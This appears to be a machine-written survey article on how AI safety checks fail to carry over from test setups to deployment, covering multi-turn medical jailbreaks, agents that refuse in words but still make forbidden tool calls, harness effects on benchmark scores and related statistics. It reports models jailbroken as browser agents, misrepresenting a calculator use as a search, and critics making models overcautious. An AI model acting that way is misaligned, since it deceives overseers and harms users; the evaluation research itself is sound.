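# Safety checks whose validity depends on the measurement setup they were designed for

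## What a safety check measures and what it holds fixed

A safety check on an AI model is any test or detector whose result serves as evidence that the model is safe enough for some use. Developers run such checks before they release a model, and outside researchers and government institutes run their own. Each check is run under test conditions: a model version, a set of prompts, tools or no tools, randomness settings, a length limit and a scoring method. People then use the model under deployment conditions, which can differ in any of these ways. A result transfers if it holds under both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-release tests and real-world behaviour.

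*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 medical scenarios. In each, a user describes a dangerous condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, announces a plan to treat it alone and asks for medication. Two follow-up messages pursue the same aim in other words, for instance by asking what clinicians usually prescribe. Answers were counted as unsafe if they recommended a drug, gave a dose, proposed a substitute or helped the user obtain one. The models gave unsafe answers to 26.4% of first messages and 63.0% of second messages. A test that stopped after one message would have passed 2,915 of the 4,000 conversations, and in 1,789 of those the model gave unsafe guidance later.

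Some of the same models ranked differently when only the wording and the position in the conversation changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe less often than GPT-5.4 Mini on the first message (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of its conversations that started safely ended in unsafe guidance, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

The three-message test has its own conditions, including no tools and no system prompt (the standing instructions a company puts before a conversation). Several percentages changed when Jamil and Schmitt made the settings uniform across models, and they call such figures protocol-dependent. Developers also keep changing the models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, based on the company's own tests.

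### The kinds of check and their vocabulary

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave, and the result is usually reported as the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates compare unlike things. A refusal benchmark gives a model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts how many it declines. A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer system. Its result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's strongest performance.

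A judge, a language model that grades another model's output, often scores these answers. Jamil and Schmitt used one for their 12,000 answers. On a sample of 1,200, it agreed with two physicians 94.3% of the time, but it found unsafe guidance in 66.0% of the sampled conversations, while the physicians found it in 70.5%.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The temperature T controls how random the draw is. The probability of a token with score s is proportional to exp(s/T), so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature 0 the software takes the top-scoring token. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. Changing the seed can change the answer to the same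 prompt, unless the temperature is 0.

A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. The harness lets the model make tool calls, which are structured commands that do things like query a database or send a payment. It also enforces the token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write during a task. Two teams that test the same model in different harnesses may therefore be testing systems with quite different capabilities.

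Some checks use a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations and returns a score, such as how likely the text is to involve misuse. A detector built on the probe flags the text when the score is above a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate.

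AUROC summarizes a detector's performance without using a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, but may push harmless cases over a fixed threshold.

### From the tested rate to the deployed rate

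Write c for the full list of test conditions and p(c) for the true failure rate under them. A check with k failures in n trials gives a measured rate m = k/n, which is an estimate of p(c). The safety claim concerns p(d), the failure rate under deployment conditions d. The error in using m for p(d) has two parts:

m − p(d) = [m − p(c)] + [p(c) − p(d)]

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the test grows, while the second does not depend on n. In the medical test, 4,000 first answers give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points around the 26.4%, assuming the answers are independent. A test a hundred times larger would cut that margin to 0.14 points, but the rate on the second message would still differ from the first-answer rate by 37 points.

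So the inference needs an assumption that p(d) is not much higher than p(c). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that without some assumption linking the two sets of requests, a clean result places no upper limit on p(d). If all the harm comes from a kind of request that the test almost never contains and users almost always send, the test comes back clean even though nearly every real request goes wrong. Kaur adds that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone, because changing the elicitation procedure or the scoring rule changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

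Some evidence suggests that test prompts are worded differently from real requests. Kaur compared two widely used lists of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of word overlap, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and real attackers may write prompts much closer to the test lists.

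A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. A fixed set of first messages at temperature 0 should score about the same every time, but repeating the test would provide no evidence about second messages. Validity is a separate property, which concerns whether the evidence supports the claim drawn from it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) divides it into construct validity (whether the output measures what people take it to measure), internal validity (whether the evidence supports the conclusion within the setting studied) and external validity (whether that support extends to the people, times and circumstances of actual use). One of the paper's examples is software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. There is good evidence that the software can do this, but deciding whether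 it should guide referrals in a given clinic requires further evidence from that setting.

The difference between p(c) and p(d) is a problem of external validity, although whether a problem counts as external can depend on the claim being made. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) illustrates this with a token limit. If a benchmark is supposed to measure what a model can do, a limit that cuts the model off makes the measurement itself invalid. If the claim covers only this model in this harness with this budget, the measurement is valid, and the problem arises when someone deploys the model with a larger budget.

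New questions of the same kind are a milder problem, which statistics can handle. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

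Scores vary both between questions and between repeated runs of the same question. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the publication, illustrates this with two sets of reasoning problems, on both of which models scored about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question and varied more between questions. On problems about logical fallacies, they varied more between runs of the same question. Adding questions would therefore do most to make the estimate for the table problems more precise, while repeating runs would help more with the fallacy problems. Neither would show how models perform on other kinds of questions, or on the same questions when they have tools.

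OpenAI is one of the few organisations that can observe p(d) directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used that access to compare forecasts with outcomes. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write a replacement and graded it. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that the method cannot forecast behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

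The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, which removes any difference in prompts, but most of the large errors remained. They estimate that if the test environment had perfectly matched deployment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Using real prompts did not make the test match deployment, because the tools and software still differed.

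### At least one failure in many tries

A small failure rate per try can mean a large chance of failure overall. If each try fails with probability p, it goes well with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a failure probability of p = 5% per query and n = 10 queries, the chance of no failures is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one is about 40%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the general form, in which each query has its own failure probability p_i and the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p_i).

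Jones and colleagues separate this effect of scale from a change of conditions. Their forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source and differ only in number. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time, which is a useful result about p(c) over many tries.

The medical example contains both effects. Of the 4,000 runs, 71.6% included an unsafe answer somewhere in the conversation, but three independent answers, each with a 26.4% chance of being unsafe, would already produce at least one in 60% of conversations. The 63.0% unsafe rate on the second answer alone is better evidence that the follow-ups weakened the refusals.

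The formula assumes that trials are independent. If one prompt in twenty always fails and the others never do, ten repeats of a randomly chosen prompt will show a failure 5% of the time, not the 40% the formula gives. Prompts written from a common template raise a similar problem. By Kaur's correction, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, provide about as much information as 150 independent prompts.

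(1 − p)^n is also the chance that a flawed model gets a clean result. Kaur calculates this for 520 independent prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench. A model that fails once in a thousand tries would pass with no failures 59% of the time, while one that fails once in a hundred would do so 0.5% of the time. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a p(c) of 1% but weak evidence against a p(c) of 0.1%.

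### Older versions of the problem

The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines a "rated operating condition" as one that must hold during measurement for an instrument to perform as designed. It generally consists of intervals for the quantity being measured and for "influence quantities", which are other quantities, such as temperature, that can affect the reading. An older wording in OIML's *rated operating conditions* (2022), a dictionary entry from the international body for legal metrology, ties the range to the instrument's maximum permissible errors. For example, a laboratory balance may be accurate to a milligram between 15 and 30 degrees but have no specified accuracy at 40. For a safety check, the influence quantities would include the harness, the model's temperature setting and the length of the conversation.

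Social scientists faced the same problem in experiments on people. In 1963 Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley gave the classic definition of external validity as the question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements a finding extends to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this concept to studies of people working with AI and advises readers to treat a single study as informative about one configuration.

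Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complained that this tradition had produced long lists of threats and hardly any statement of when a result does carry over. They looked for "licensing assumptions" instead. In their first example, a trial in Los Angeles has measured the effect of a treatment in each age group, and the question is what the effect would be in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, the answer is a weighted average:

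effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect in Los Angeles at that age) × (share of New Yorkers of that age)

The same arithmetic works for failure rates. Among the medical conversations that began safely, the second answer was unsafe 79.9% of the time when the follow-up compared the user with other people, and 21.5% when it was about pharmacies or how to obtain the drug. The overall rate would be about 51% in a population that sent the two kinds equally often, and about 27% in one that sent nine pharmacy questions for every comparison. This holds only if each kind of message has the same failure rate in both populations. Jamil and Schmitt warn that their breakdowns are descriptive, since the scenarios behind the different follow-ups may differ in other ways.

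The assumption can fail, as in Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, which replaces age with language skill, a variable merely correlated with age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger and the two cities have the same mix of ages, reweighting by skill introduces an error where there was none. The right formula depends on why the populations differ, and the figures alone don't show why.

Reweighting also requires the test to include every kind of case that occurs in deployment. If the test included no conversations with tools, no choice of weights can produce a failure rate for them.

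## Refusal tests in chat and models that can call tools

Most refusal benchmarks score only text, but companies connect models to tools that look up customer files, change records and send messages. People can filter or ignore harmful text, whereas a forbidden tool call may cause harm as soon as it runs.

A model that refuses harmful requests in chat may not refuse them when it can call tools. Developers teach models to refuse mainly by rewarding good text answers, and a tool call is a different kind of output. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by giving models similar harmful requests with and without tools.

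### Browser agents and AgentHarm, 2024

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, built BrowserART, a test for models that read web pages, click and type. It has 100 harmful browser tasks, each with a chat version. For example, one chat request asks for an email that tricks someone into revealing their social security number, and the browser version asks the agent to write the email to a given address. In the conference version, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), GPT-4o attempted 12% of the undisguised requests in chat and 74% in the browser. Agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10% of the browser tasks.

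In another condition, between chat and browser, the models received the browser tasks and dummy tools, such as one for sending email, but no browser. They refused about as reliably as in chat. Putting 25,000 tokens of web page content before the chat requests also made little difference, except for Gemini 1.5. The large drop appeared only in the full browser harness, which combines page contents, a history of past actions and instructions for acting as an agent. So for these models, the chat result held for simple tool use but not for the more complicated browser harness.

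*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks that require several tool calls, with imitation tools to carry them out, and rewords 76 of them as chat questions. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat questions and 50.0% of the tool tasks. Three Claude models also refused more often in chat, but by only about 7 percentage points, or a handful of tasks. With a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% in chat and 29.5% with tools, while Claude 3 Haiku refused 72.7% in chat and 90.9% with tools.

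Later work found the same gap in other kinds of agent. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), putting a model inside a coding agent multiplied the success rate of jailbreaks by 1.6 on average.

### Refusing in words and making the call anyway

Kumar and colleagues noticed that some agents wrote an apology and then kept clicking. Separate totals for refusals and harmful actions can't show how common this is. If a model refuses in half its runs and acts harmfully in half, the refusals and harmful actions could occur in the same runs or in entirely different ones.

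Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, therefore scored both in the same run. They call a run text-safe if the model's final message contains a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the test. A run is call-safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. Then

GAP = text-safe and not call-safe

A second measure, LEAK, counts runs in which the model made a forbidden call and personal data appeared in its text.

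In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. In each domain the model was an assistant with four or five mock tools, such as one that queries clinical data. Each domain had seven scenarios in which the user asked for forbidden data, either directly or through role-play, claimed authority or an invented emergency, and two control scenarios in which the user asked for permitted data. They varied the system prompt, the wording and the monitoring of tool calls, and ran every combination three times. This gave 17,420 usable results, 13,533 of them from the forbidden-data scenarios.

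One of the three system prompts told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and to explain its refusal if a request seemed to break privacy rules. Even with this safety-reinforced prompt, every model produced GAP cases, 219 in total, or about 5% of the runs. In 167 of them the model made exactly one forbidden call. Almost half came from the legal domain.

GAP was much more common for some combinations of model and prompt than for others. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs, or 79.3%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%. A company that monitored its agent by looking for text refusals would have missed the forbidden calls in most of the runs where GPT-5.2 refused.

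Some of these cases are less strange than they sound, because the final message comes after all the tool calls. A model could make the forbidden query to the patient records, look at the result and then decline to pass it on to the user. That run has the same GAP score as one where the model had decided to refuse all along.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) provide evidence that avoids this problem. They gave seven small open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. When a model called the tool, 33.6% of the time it also wrote a refusal in the same turn, before seeing the page. However, fetching a page is a much milder act than opening a patient's file.

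A model can make every forbidden call and still have a GAP of zero if it never refuses in text, because GAP counts only runs with a written refusal. Under the neutral prompt, GLM-4.7 had a lower GAP rate than GPT-5.2 (7% versus 21%) because it refused less, yet it made forbidden calls in more runs (77% versus 69%). Cartagena and Teixeira therefore treat the share of call-safe runs as the main safety measure and use GAP to judge how far a written refusal can be trusted.

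### The effect of the system prompt

The call-safe share depended heavily on the system prompt. The neutral prompt described the assistant's job and included an instruction to use the available tools to help. One of the other two prompts added a few sentences about authorisation and privacy, and the other added a few about calling tools proactively. The table gives the percentage of forbidden-data runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

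| Model | Neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

A company that deploys a model may well want its system prompt to encourage tool use. GPT-5.2 would fail 27% of the time for a tester who used the safety-reinforced prompt, but in 84% of comparable runs for a customer who used the tool-encouraging prompt.

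A run can be call-safe in two ways: the model calls nothing, or it makes only permitted calls. So

call-safe share = share with no calls + (share with calls × call-safe share among those)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the neutral prompt, this is 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.24, or about 0.80. Most of its advantage came from the 74% of runs in which it called no tool. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models was call-safe only 11 to 24% of the time. The safety-reinforced prompt also worked mainly by preventing calls. It raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without any call from 22% to 67%, but raised the call-safe share of the remaining runs only from 11% to 15%.

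Making no tool call is often the right response to a forbidden request, but a model that simply avoids tools gets the same credit. DeepSeek V3.2 scored better when told to use tools more, mainly because it used them less often. Its share of runs without a call rose from 7% to 35%, and Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why. The control scenarios don't show whether a model is cautious or just inactive, because they were designed to catch permitted requests that led to calls the scoring rules count as forbidden. This happened in 3.8% of all control runs and 14.2% of DeepSeek's.

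System prompts also affected the other experiments' results. In AgentHarm, an instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 82.6%, but Mistral Large 2's rate only reached 32.7%, up from 1.1%. When Nawal and colleagues combined a safety warning with a more restrictive tool description, the average rate of harmful calls across six models fell from 57.4% to 43.2%, though it rose slightly for Qwen2.5-7B.

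How much harm a forbidden call does depends partly on the access controls behind the tool. The mock tools in *Mind the GAP* had no login or permission check and returned all their data whatever the query. In four of the six domains, any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden. In one run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it, said it would not play along, and then tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. It was right about the controls in that run, because software was blocking forbidden calls. This software reduced LEAK by 6 to 31 points under the neutral prompt, with no detectable change in how often models attempted the calls. The call-safe rates therefore measure what models attempt, and a company with good access controls would suffer less harm than they suggest.

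### The same request in chat and with tools

*Mind the GAP* did not test its requests without tools, so it can't show whether a refusal in an ordinary chat test predicts what the model does when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: a chat message without tools, an ordinary request with tools, and a request with tools and added pressure. The harmful prompts therefore form 384 matched sets. Tool calls were classified as safe or unsafe by twenty fixed rules, which covered problems such as asking for protected data or lacking an approval number. A judge decided whether the chat answer was a refusal.

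Their main measure, conditioned divergence, is

divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call) / (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of the 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. When the matched requests came with tools, it made an unsafe call in 51.9% of those 289 cases, or about 150. A chat-only test would have counted all 150 as successful refusals.

According to the published rates, Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on 54.4% of all 384 requests, or about 209. Subtracting the 150 requests that it refused in chat leaves 59 unsafe calls on the 95 requests it did not refuse, or 62%. The risk of an unsafe call was therefore only modestly lower for requests it refused in chat, at 52%. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other models, using the ordinary requests with tools.

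| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

A chat refusal carries some information, since every model was less likely to make an unsafe tool call on a request it had refused in chat. However, chat refusal rates were a poor way to compare models. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen3-14B made nearly twice as many unsafe calls.

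The low figures at the bottom of the table are less reassuring than they look. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, Command R's divergence rose from 8% to 18%. A safety-reinforced prompt lowered divergence for all five models, to 3% for Gemma but only to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

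The matched requests differ in wording as well as tool access, since the chat versions never mention tools and the tool versions ask for particular ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot attribute the unsafe calls to the tools alone. The evidence on wording is mixed. Cartagena and Teixeira compared prompts that named a tool with prompts that only described the goal, and found a significant difference in call-safe rates for only one of six models, GPT-5.2, where the difference was 10 points. Which change is responsible matters little to someone deciding whether to rely on a chat test, because people who use an agent will also word their requests for an agent.

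A harder problem is that a refusal is ambiguous when the model has no tools. Many of the harmful requests ask the model to fetch or send something, such as a student's academic history, which it can't do in chat. Llama answered one such request by saying only that it couldn't fulfil it, which could mean either that it objected to the request or that it had no way to carry it out. If some of the chat refusals reflected inability, part of the divergence comes from the model gaining an ability, and the chat test wasn't measuring willingness to refuse in those cases.

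The unsafe calls are also limited as evidence, because no system executed them. In one transcript, a user asks Gemma to fetch a patient's record quietly, without an access request. Gemma refuses and asks for the patient's number, but in the same answer it calls the record tool for patient 12345, a number the user never gave, with protected health information enabled. In a real hospital, that call might return an error or open another patient's record.

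### The refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for an internal cause. They averaged each model's activations on harmful chat prompts and subtracted the average on benign ones. The difference is a direction in activation space, and they treat how far a prompt's activations point along it as the strength of the model's refusal signal.

In four of the five models, the signal was weaker on average when the harmful request came with tools. The fifth, Llama, showed no clear change. In all five, a weaker signal was associated with unsafe tool calls (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86).

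To test whether the weak signal causes the unsafe calls, they ran the models on tool prompts and replaced the signal with its value from the matched chat prompt. Qwen3-14B had made unsafe calls on half of 300 prompts. Restoring the signal prevented 24% of these calls, or about 36 out of 150, mostly because the model made no call at all. The share prevented was between 13% and 34% in Mistral, Llama and Command R. It reached 90% in Gemma, which had made only about 40 unsafe calls and almost always made no call in the cases where one was prevented. When the models still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80% of the time. The signal seems to influence whether a model makes a call much more than which call it makes.

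"Refusal signal" may not be the right name for it. If it drove refusals, removing it should make a model refuse less in chat. Refusals fell in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen3-14B and from 66% to 100% in Gemma. Llama's results were also inconsistent across experiments, with an unsafe call rate of 29% in the main comparison and 61% on the prompts used for restoring the signal. The evidence that tools weaken some internal correlate of refusal in these models is fairly good, but the unsafe calls are still mostly unexplained.

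Cartagena and Teixeira suggested that models choose their words and their tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training mostly affects the words. Nawal and colleagues tested this idea by training seven models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 benign requests with normal answers, with no tool calls in the training data. In three models, the rate of harmful calls on new requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still made at least 95% of the benign calls. So refusal training on text alone can reduce harmful tool calls. But the other four models lost some or all of their benign tool use or produced garbled calls, and each model was trained only once.

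### Harmful answers without a tool call

Testing only the tool calls would create the opposite blind spot, because a model can skip the tool and still give a harmful answer from memory. Nawal and colleagues count both:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

Mistral-7B called the web tool on 7.8% of harmful requests. It gave a harmful answer after every call and on 64.5% of the requests where it made no call, for a total of about 67% (0.078 × 1 + 0.922 × 0.645). Counting only the harmful answers that involved the tool would have given 7.8%. Two of the other six models, both Llamas, never gave a harmful answer without a call, so the share of harmful answers missed this way can range from none to most, depending on the model.

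### Newer models

The matched chat and tool comparisons above used either models from 2024 or open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. *Mind the GAP* tested the strongest of these models, some of which developers have since replaced. Newer models may have had more safety training for tool use.

Anthropic now tests the misuse of agents separately from chat. Its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, cover malicious requests to agents that write code or operate a computer. The Claude Sonnet 5 card reports that the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but also refuses more legitimate ones. The Claude Mythos 5.1 card reports that the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Both results compare models in agentic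 use, so they don't show whether, or by how much, refusals of malicious requests drop between chat and tool use.

The system prompt still matters for these models, at least in chat. Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on claude.ai, its consumer service, than through direct access without a system prompt. A business that builds its own agent on the model writes its own instructions, so the claude.ai result may overstate how well that agent would handle harmful requests.

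## The same safety questions in another answer format or harness

The comparisons of chat and tool use usually changed the wording of a request along with the tools. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) kept the questions largely the same and changed the harness around the model, to test whether a bare model's safety score still holds when a company builds the model into a larger system. The October 2026 version of the paper analyses 60,112 scored answers from six models as available in February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2.

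The idea came from a 2024 joint exercise by government AI institutes. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an essay about the first version of the study, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. They traced the differences to token limits and to how their software read the answers.

Gringras took the questions from existing benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with short passages about people from different groups. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the right choice is then an option such as "not answerable". TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions. In the sycophancy questions, a user states an opinion and then asks for the model's, and the model fails if it picks the answer the user favours. These three benchmarks are multiple choice, and a program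 reads off the chosen letter. The fourth, a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that look dangerous, and a model should refuse only the dangerous ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored these free-text answers after software removed the model's name and traces of the harness to hide where each answer came from.

A "safe" answer therefore means something different on each benchmark, and an overcautious answer can count as unsafe. None of the four benchmarks tests for deception or dangerous capabilities, so the study can't show whether such tests are equally sensitive to format and harness.

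Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data, so that a chance result could not later be presented as a prediction. The registered plan mistakenly took its "sycophancy" set from a collection about models' self-knowledge, with questions such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. The set therefore lacked construct validity, because it measured factual recall instead of sycophancy. Gringras registered a replacement set in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control with no safety content.

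### The three harnesses

In direct use, the model receives and answers the question in a single call. Gringras compared this with three common ways of organising several calls.

- ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", has the model write down a thought, take an action and read the result, and repeat this before it answers. The only tools here were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, so this version was closer to a request to think step by step than to a real agent.
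- In the multi-agent harness, one copy of the model drafts an answer. A second copy, with different instructions, looks for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy revises the draft.
- In map-reduce, one call splits the question into sub-questions and up to three "workers" answer them separately. A last call receives the workers' answers together with the original question and chooses an option.

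The table shows how the share of safe answers changed from direct use, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The overall drop of 7.3 points under map-reduce means one extra failure for about every 14 questions. That figure depends on the mix of questions, because TruthfulQA and BBQ each supplied about 800 and the other two benchmarks supplied 500 each. If all four benchmarks counted equally, the drop would be about 5.2 points, or one extra failure for about every 19 questions. On TruthfulQA alone, there is one extra failure for every five questions.

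GPT-5.2 improved on XSTest/OR-Bench, refusing 37.1% of the harmless requests under map-reduce compared with 57.1% in direct use. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the dangerous requests under map-reduce, 83.2% compared with 94.4%.

Gringras built most of the test software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and small choices about prompts or answer formats could have favoured that model. Without Opus, the map-reduce drop is 5.6 points, so the main result doesn't depend on it. Excluding Opus can't show whether the software treats the remaining models evenly, and Gringras asks another team to replicate the study with software built using a different model.

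### Testing for equivalence

If a test finds no significant difference between direct use and a harness, the harness may have no effect, or the test may be too small to detect one. An equivalence test can tell these apart. The researcher first fixes a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tries to reject two hypotheses:

true difference ≤ −Δ, and true difference ≥ +Δ

If the researcher can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin Δ. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

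Gringras set Δ in advance at 2 points, the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. The multi-agent estimate was −0.8 points, with a 95% interval, which is wider than the 90% interval, of −1.5 to −0.2. The 95% interval excludes zero, so the effect is statistically significant, but it lies within the 2-point margin, so the effect is too small to matter by Gringras's standard. ReAct gave much the same result.

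In a separate experiment, changing the answer format moved the factual-recall control's score by −1.0 point, with an interval from −16 to +15. The difference is not significant, but with only ten questions, the true effect could still be large in either direction.

The overall result for the multi-agent harness is misleading because its loss on BBQ and its gain on TruthfulQA nearly cancel. Gringras ran the equivalence test on each benchmark separately, and only four of the twelve comparisons passed: ReAct on BBQ, TruthfulQA and sycophancy, and multi-agent on XSTest/OR-Bench. For example, a company that adds a critic to a system for screening job applicants would learn more from the BBQ result than from the average.

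How much a 2-point drop matters also depends on the starting level. A fall from 98% to 96% safe doubles the number of failures, while a fall from 70% to 68% raises it by about 7%.

On BBQ, the critic seems to have made the models overcautious. When the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, but when it did not, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. A second experiment kept the number of calls fixed and varied only the review instructions. Insistent instructions to look for bias lowered every model's BBQ score, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. On passages that contained the answer, the models chose "unknown" 31.6% of the time, up from 9.4%. Similar instructions about misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points. Neutral instructions changed the BBQ scores by less than 4 points, so the wording of the review mattered more than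 the extra calls.

### The missing answer options

Map-reduce has a different problem, because its workers rarely receive the answer options. Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs on three models. In half of the runs, the original question visibly contained answer options. The workers received 423 sub-questions in total, and only eight contained any options. So most workers answered an open-ended question, often about only part of the original, and the last call had to match their answers to options the workers had not received.

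Gringras then tested each of five models on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions, using a version of map-reduce that gave every worker the answer options.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
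| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The first three columns of numbers are safe answers out of 200. Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. The missing options therefore probably account for much of the loss on these two benchmarks. But the restored version also told the workers to consider the options, so part of the 60% may come from that instruction.

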